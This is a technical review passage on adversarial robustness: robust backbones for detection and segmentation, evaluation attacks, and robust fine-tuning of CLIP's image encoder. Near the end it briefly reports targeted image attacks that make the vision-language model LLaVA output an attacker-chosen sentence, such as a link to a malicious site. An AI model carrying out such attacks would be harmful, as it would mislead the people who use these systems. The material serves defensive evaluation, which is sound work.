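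### Ordinary training from robust backbones

Salman and colleagues trained detectors on VOC and COCO, and instance segmentation models on COCO, all with unaltered images. They used the default settings of the public Detectron2 software and changed only the ResNet-50 backbone. On all three tasks, the best robust backbone gave a higher AP than the ordinary one. This result is more convincing because the defaults were developed for ordinary backbones and were not tuned for robust ones.

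However, the ordinary backbone in this comparison wasn't the best one available. The default settings suit an earlier version of ResNet-50, and other users had already noticed that the version Salman and colleagues used performs worse with them. The best robust backbones still beat the earlier version's published results on VOC detection and COCO instance segmentation. On COCO detection they fell 0.07 points short, so switching to a robust backbone gained slightly less than switching to the earlier ordinary version would have.

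The robust backbones also had more chances to get the best score. For VOC, Salman and colleagues compared twelve of them with one ordinary backbone. For COCO, they tried every ε in shorter training runs, then trained only the best three on the full schedule.

The best ε for these tasks is probably small. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, by Yamada and Otani, the four robust backbones scored lower on clean images as ε rose from 0.1 to 5, both for COCO detection and for semantic segmentation on the ADE20K scene dataset.

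### Robustness to noise, blur and weather

Yamada and Otani mainly asked whether resistance to common image corruptions carries over. They applied 15 corruptions in four groups (noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as compression) and measured the relative drop in performance:

$$1-\frac{\text{mean score on corrupted images}}{\text{score on clean images}}$$

The study compared four backbones. Three were ResNet-50s: an ordinary one, one trained on ImageNet images altered with a method called ANT, and one trained on images altered with DeepAugment and AugMix combined. The fourth was Swin-T, a small Swin transformer about the size of a ResNet-50, with ordinary pretraining. The table gives the relative drop in per cent with a frozen backbone, first for COCO detection and then for ADE20K segmentation.

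| Backbone | Noise | Blur | Digital | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 36.1 / 49.0 | 44.0 / 29.4 | 21.2 / 17.0 | 17.6 / 25.7 |
| ResNet-50, ANT | 21.9 / 17.8 | 39.3 / 23.4 | 17.7 / 13.0 | 16.2 / 25.6 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 16.4 / 20.1 | 29.3 / 19.5 | 15.5 / 13.0 | 11.3 / 19.1 |
| Swin-T | 18.0 / 13.6 | 38.2 / 23.5 | 17.9 / 16.4 | 10.1 / 14.3 |

With frozen weights, both altered-image methods reduced the drop in every column, though ANT barely helped against weather on ADE20K. Some of the benefit remained after full fine-tuning on detection and segmentation, but Swin-T then had the smallest drop on both tasks. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had been the most robust of the four models. After full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, neither altered-image method helped, and the ordinary ResNet-50 had the smallest drop.

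Yamada and Otani suggest that fine-tuning can erase robustness stored in the weights but not robustness that comes from the architecture. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate the architecture, because Swin-T used training settings designed for it, while the ResNets used other software's defaults, with a separately tuned learning rate for detection.

A lower learning rate might preserve more of what the backbone learned. To test this, a ResNet-50 pretrained with PRIME, another corruption method, was fine-tuned at several learning rates with the same amount of computation. Lower rates gave a smaller relative drop on corrupted images but also lower clean scores. On COCO, scores on corrupted images fell too, so the model with the smallest relative drop did worse on both clean and corrupted images.

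The same problem appeared on COCO when PRIME was used during fine-tuning as well as pretraining. The relative drop improved from 22.3% to 21.2%, but AP fell from 36.4 to 31.5 on clean images and from 28.3 to 24.8 on corrupted ones. On ADE20K, mIoU on corrupted images rose from 28.6 to 30.6, with no loss on clean images. Practitioners should therefore compare scores on corrupted images before relying on the relative drop.

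The choice of ε complicates the paper's conclusion that adversarial pretraining doesn't help robustness transfer. Among the four adversarially trained backbones, the one trained with ε = 0.1 had the smallest drop from corruption on ImageNet but the largest after fine-tuning for detection and segmentation. By the paper's measure, then, a larger ε helped on the new tasks. But it also lowered the clean scores, so the smaller drop may not mean better performance on corrupted images.

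These findings are compatible with those of Salman and colleagues, who measured AP on clean images. Yamada and Otani measured how much of the clean score remained after corruption, and a backbone can improve either measure without improving the other. Neither study attacked the finished detectors, so neither shows whether adversarial robustness remains after ordinary training on these tasks.

### Adversarial training of detectors

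Attacks on a detector can target the class labels, the box positions or both. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) tested all three with 20-step PGD. It first retested earlier defences with a step size of ε/4 instead of ε. One defence, AARD, had a claimed AP50 of 41.5% under the attack on class labels. With the smaller step size, its AP50 was 0.7%, lower than the 1.3% for a detector with no defence.

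They then trained detectors adversarially, starting from the robust ResNet-50 released by Salman and colleagues. To save time, they used "free" adversarial training, which processes each batch several times and updates both the weights and the perturbation with each backward pass. This takes about as long as ordinary training. With four repeats per batch, free training reached 32.2% AP50 under attack. Ten-step PGD training reached 32.4% but took about ten times as long.

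AP50 depended on the number of repeats. With two repeats, it was 75.7% on clean images but only 25.7% under attack. With six, it was lower than with four, both on clean images and under attack.

The next table separates the effect of the backbone from the effects of the training settings for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on VOC with ε = 8/255. The attack targets the class labels. A relative learning rate of 1 means that the backbone and the new modules have the same learning rate.

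| Starting backbone | Optimizer | Relative backbone learning rate | Clean AP50 (%) | AP50 under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ImageNet | SGD | 1 | 44.6 | 15.7 |
| Ordinary, ImageNet then VOC | SGD | 1 | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Robust, ImageNet | SGD | 1 | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Ordinary, ImageNet | AdamW | 1 | 48.4 | 18.3 |
| Ordinary, ImageNet then VOC | AdamW | 1 | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Robust, ImageNet | AdamW | 1 | 54.2 | 21.2 |
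| Robust, ImageNet | AdamW | 0.1 | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Robust, ImageNet | AdamW | 0 (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |

The paper mainly compares the earlier approach, at 19.0%, with the new one, at 32.2%, but the new one also uses a different optimizer and a lower backbone learning rate. With SGD and everything else equal, the robust backbone adds 10 points to the better of the two ordinary results, but with AdamW at the full learning rate it adds only 1.2 points.

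This is probably because AdamW at the full learning rate changes the backbone so much that it loses most of its robustness. Freezing the backbone restores nearly all of the benefit. Relative learning rates from 0.01 to 0.1 do slightly better, with AP50 between 30.8% and 32.2% under attack, but at 0.2 AP50 falls to 28.5%.

In a controlled comparison in adversarial fine-tuning, changing only the backbone learning rate changed AP50 under attack by up to 11 points. This is a large effect, although AP50 and classification accuracy aren't directly comparable. A practitioner who tested a robust backbone only with AdamW at the full learning rate would have concluded that it hardly helped.

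Li and colleagues don't report results for an ordinary backbone trained at the lower learning rate. It probably wouldn't match the new method, since an ordinary backbone has to change a lot to become robust. Even when trained for up to ten times as long, models that started from an ordinary backbone remained much less robust than those trained with the new method.

The advantage also appears on COCO with three types of detector. The table gives AP50 (%) on clean images and under the attack on class labels at ε = 4/255.

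| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial, ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarial, robust ResNet-50 | Adversarial, robust ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 | 55.4 / 32.4 |
| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 53.8 / 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

The robust ResNet-50 raises AP50 for every detector, both on clean images and under attack. It also raises the share of clean AP50 that remains under attack, from 45% to 52% for Faster R-CNN and from 41% to 56% for DN-DETR. Better clean detection therefore explains only part of the gain under attack.

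Replacing the robust ResNet-50 with a robust ConvNeXt-T, a newer network with a similar number of parameters, adds another 4 to 7 points under attack. The choice of detector matters less, since the three detectors differ by at most 2.5 points when they use the same robust backbone.

The quality of the adversarial pretraining also matters. Two groups had each adversarially trained a ConvNeXt-T, and their models reached 44.4% and 48.8% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. All three detectors scored 2.2 to 3.1 points higher in AP50 under attack when they used the more robust model.

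This may seem surprising, because the new modules make up a large part of a detector. In DN-DETR with a ResNet-50, they have about 20 million parameters, compared with 23 million in the backbone. Li and colleagues suggest that a small disturbance grows as it passes through a network, so suppressing it early is best.

In a ResNet-50 classifier for 100 ImageNet classes, adversarially training only the first half of the network gave 38.6% robust accuracy, while training only the second half gave 9.9%. Shafahi and colleagues' experiments on retraining different blocks also pointed to the importance of the early layers.

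The resulting detectors are still far from secure. With a robust ResNet-50, AP on small objects is only 5% to 7% under attack, and the attacks mostly cause detectors to miss objects or report objects where there is only background. These figures could be too high, since Li and colleagues used PGD rather than a varied set of attacks like AutoAttack, which is slow on detectors and partly specific to classification.

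### Adversarial training of segmenters

Segmentation has had similar problems with weak tests. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, found that several models reported to be robust had no robustness under stronger attacks. They also found that training only on adversarial examples, without mixing in clean images, was important for any robustness.

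An attack on a segmenter is harder to design because it has to change the predictions for 100,000 pixels or more at once. The usual cross-entropy loss works poorly because pixels that are already wrong have the largest gradients, so they influence the attack more than the pixels that are still correct.

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, proposed three losses that avoid this. The simplest drops the pixels that are already wrong:

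$$\sum_{a}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_a=y_a\big]\;\mathrm{CE}(u_a,y_a)$$

Here a indexes the pixels, u_a is the list of class scores for a pixel, ŷ_a is the predicted class and y_a is the true one. The bracketed term is 1 for a correctly classified pixel and 0 for a misclassified one. The second loss gives more weight to pixels of rare classes, because mIoU weights every class equally. The third replaces cross-entropy with a measure whose gradient shrinks as the prediction for a pixel becomes more wrong.

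Their test, SEA, runs an attack with each loss and keeps the worst result. Each attack starts at twice the allowed ε and shrinks the perturbation in stages. For one robust model at ε = 12/255, an earlier attack left 45.3% of pixels correct, while SEA left 28.1%. SEA has no gradient-free attack, so it could still miss gradient masking.

Croce and colleagues then compared robust and ordinary ImageNet backbones in adversarial training at ε = 4/255. The table shows mIoU in per cent for a segmenter with a ConvNeXt-T backbone. Relative compute is the number of attack and weight-update passes over the whole run, scaled so that the run with the fewest passes on each dataset is 1.

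| Dataset | Backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | Relative cost | Clean | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 1 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| VOC | Robust | 2 | 50 | 1 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 |
| VOC | Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 6 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 |
| VOC | Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 2 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| VOC | Robust | 5 | 50 | 2 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
| VOC | Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 12 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 |
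| ADE20K | Robust | 5 | 32 | 1 | 25.2 | 13.7 | 5.0 |
| ADE20K | Ordinary | 5 | 128 | 4 | 26.1 | 12.8 | 3.3 |
| ADE20K | Robust | 5 | 128 | 4 | 31.7 | 17.2 | 4.9 |

With two attack steps and 50 epochs, the ordinary backbone produces an excellent segmenter with no robustness, while the robust backbone gives 60.8% mIoU under attack. The classifiers in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* failed differently, because they could barely learn the task. The two-step attack was probably too weak to make the segmenter with the ordinary backbone robust, at least in a short run.

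On VOC, the robust backbone mainly saves training time. With five attack steps, the ordinary backbone catches up after 300 epochs, using six times the compute. On ADE20K, the robust backbone does slightly better under attack after 32 epochs than the ordinary one does after 128. Croce and colleagues don't report a longer ADE20K run from the ordinary backbone, so it might catch up there too.

This differs from the detection results, where longer training from an ordinary backbone didn't close the gap. The cause is unclear because the backbones, training attacks and tasks all differed. Both studies support using the robust backbone when compute is limited, and starting from a public checkpoint adds almost no compute. Without a checkpoint, Li and colleagues estimate that adversarial pretraining takes three or four times as much compute as ordinary pretraining.

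### Zero-shot recognition with CLIP

CLIP has two networks, an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, which turn images and text into vectors in the same space. To classify an image x, the user writes a prompt t_k such as "A photo of a dog" for each class k. CLIP then picks the class whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity to the image:

$$\arg\max_{k}\;\cos\big(\varphi(x),\psi(t_k)\big)$$

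Zero-shot recognition needs only a new list of prompts for each new dataset, so there is no adaptation stage that could destroy robustness. If adversarial tuning makes the image encoder robust, every later use could benefit.

TeCoA, a method from Mao and colleagues, adversarially trains CLIP's image encoder on labelled ImageNet images. It uses the cosine similarities between images and class prompts as class scores in a cross-entropy loss. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two weaknesses in TeCoA. First, it only protects the relationship between images and the ImageNet prompts, so it can distort features that other classes need. Second, cosine similarity ignores the length of the image vector, so training can change that length freely. This causes problems for systems that use the vector directly, such as models that answer questions about images.

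Their alternative, FARE, needs no labels or text. It trains the new encoder φ to give an attacked image z nearly the same vector as the original encoder φ₀ gives the clean image x:

$$\min_{\varphi}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\varphi(z)-\varphi_0(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

FARE's loss resembles the penalty Shafahi and colleagues used to keep new features close to old ones, but it computes the new features on attacked images, so training can start from an ordinary encoder.

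Keeping the vectors close also protects zero-shot accuracy. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that, for any prompt t,

$$\big|\cos(\varphi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\varphi_0(x),\psi(t))\big|\;\le\;\frac{2\,\|\varphi(x)-\varphi_0(x)\|_2}{\max\big(\|\varphi(x)\|_2,\|\varphi_0(x)\|_2\big)}$$

For example, if the longer vector has length 10 and tuning moves the vector by 1, no similarity can change by more than 0.2. The chosen class then stays the same if it led every other class by more than 0.4. The guarantee is useful only if tuning keeps the vectors very close, and it doesn't establish how often that happens.

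TeCoA and FARE both tuned CLIP on ImageNet for two epochs with ten PGD steps, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues found that the original CLIP had no robustness in zero-shot classification. TeCoA added robustness but lost a lot of clean accuracy on datasets other than ImageNet. FARE kept more clean accuracy and was more robust in most comparisons.

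They also put each encoder into LLaVA, a model that describes images and answers questions about them, without retraining the rest of it. The table shows scores on clean images and under attack at ℓ∞ ε = 4/255. The average covers two captioning and two question-answering datasets. Captioning scores can exceed 100, so the average is useful for ranking the encoders but isn't a percentage.

| Image encoder | Tuning ε | COCO captions | VQAv2 questions | Average of four datasets |
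|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 115.5 / 3.1 | 74.5 / 0.0 | 76.2 / 1.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 98.4 / 30.3 | 66.9 / 21.8 | 61.6 / 19.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 109.9 / 31.0 | 71.7 / 23.0 | 71.1 / 20.1 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 88.3 / 35.3 | 63.2 / 31.7 | 55.2 / 24.0 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 102.4 / 40.9 | 68.3 / 30.5 | 65.0 / 26.3 |

FARE's main advantage is on clean images, where it averages almost ten points higher than TeCoA at either tuning ε. Its lead under attack is only one or two points, and TeCoA is slightly more robust on VQAv2 with a tuning ε of 4/255. In OpenFlamingo, a similar model, TeCoA with a tuning ε of 2/255 also did better under the 4/255 attack, averaging 13.3 compared with FARE's 11.9.

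A larger ε in fine-tuning usually improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. With FARE, raising ε from 2/255 to 4/255 lowers average clean accuracy by 6.1 points and raises average accuracy under attack by 6.2. The smaller value is better if attacks are rare or weak.

Only the encoders tuned at the larger value, 4/255, fully resisted targeted attacks in the tests. These attacks alter an image so that the model produces a sentence the attacker chose, such as an invitation to visit a malicious website. A model can block them and still lose more than half of its average score under ordinary attacks, because forcing an exact sentence is harder than spoiling an answer.

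*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) builds on TeCoA and FARE. It describes TeCoA as prone to overfitting and notes that FARE avoids this by not relying on the text encoder. It proposes quality text-guided adversarial fine-tuning (QT-AFT), which brings language back into training to improve zero-shot robustness.
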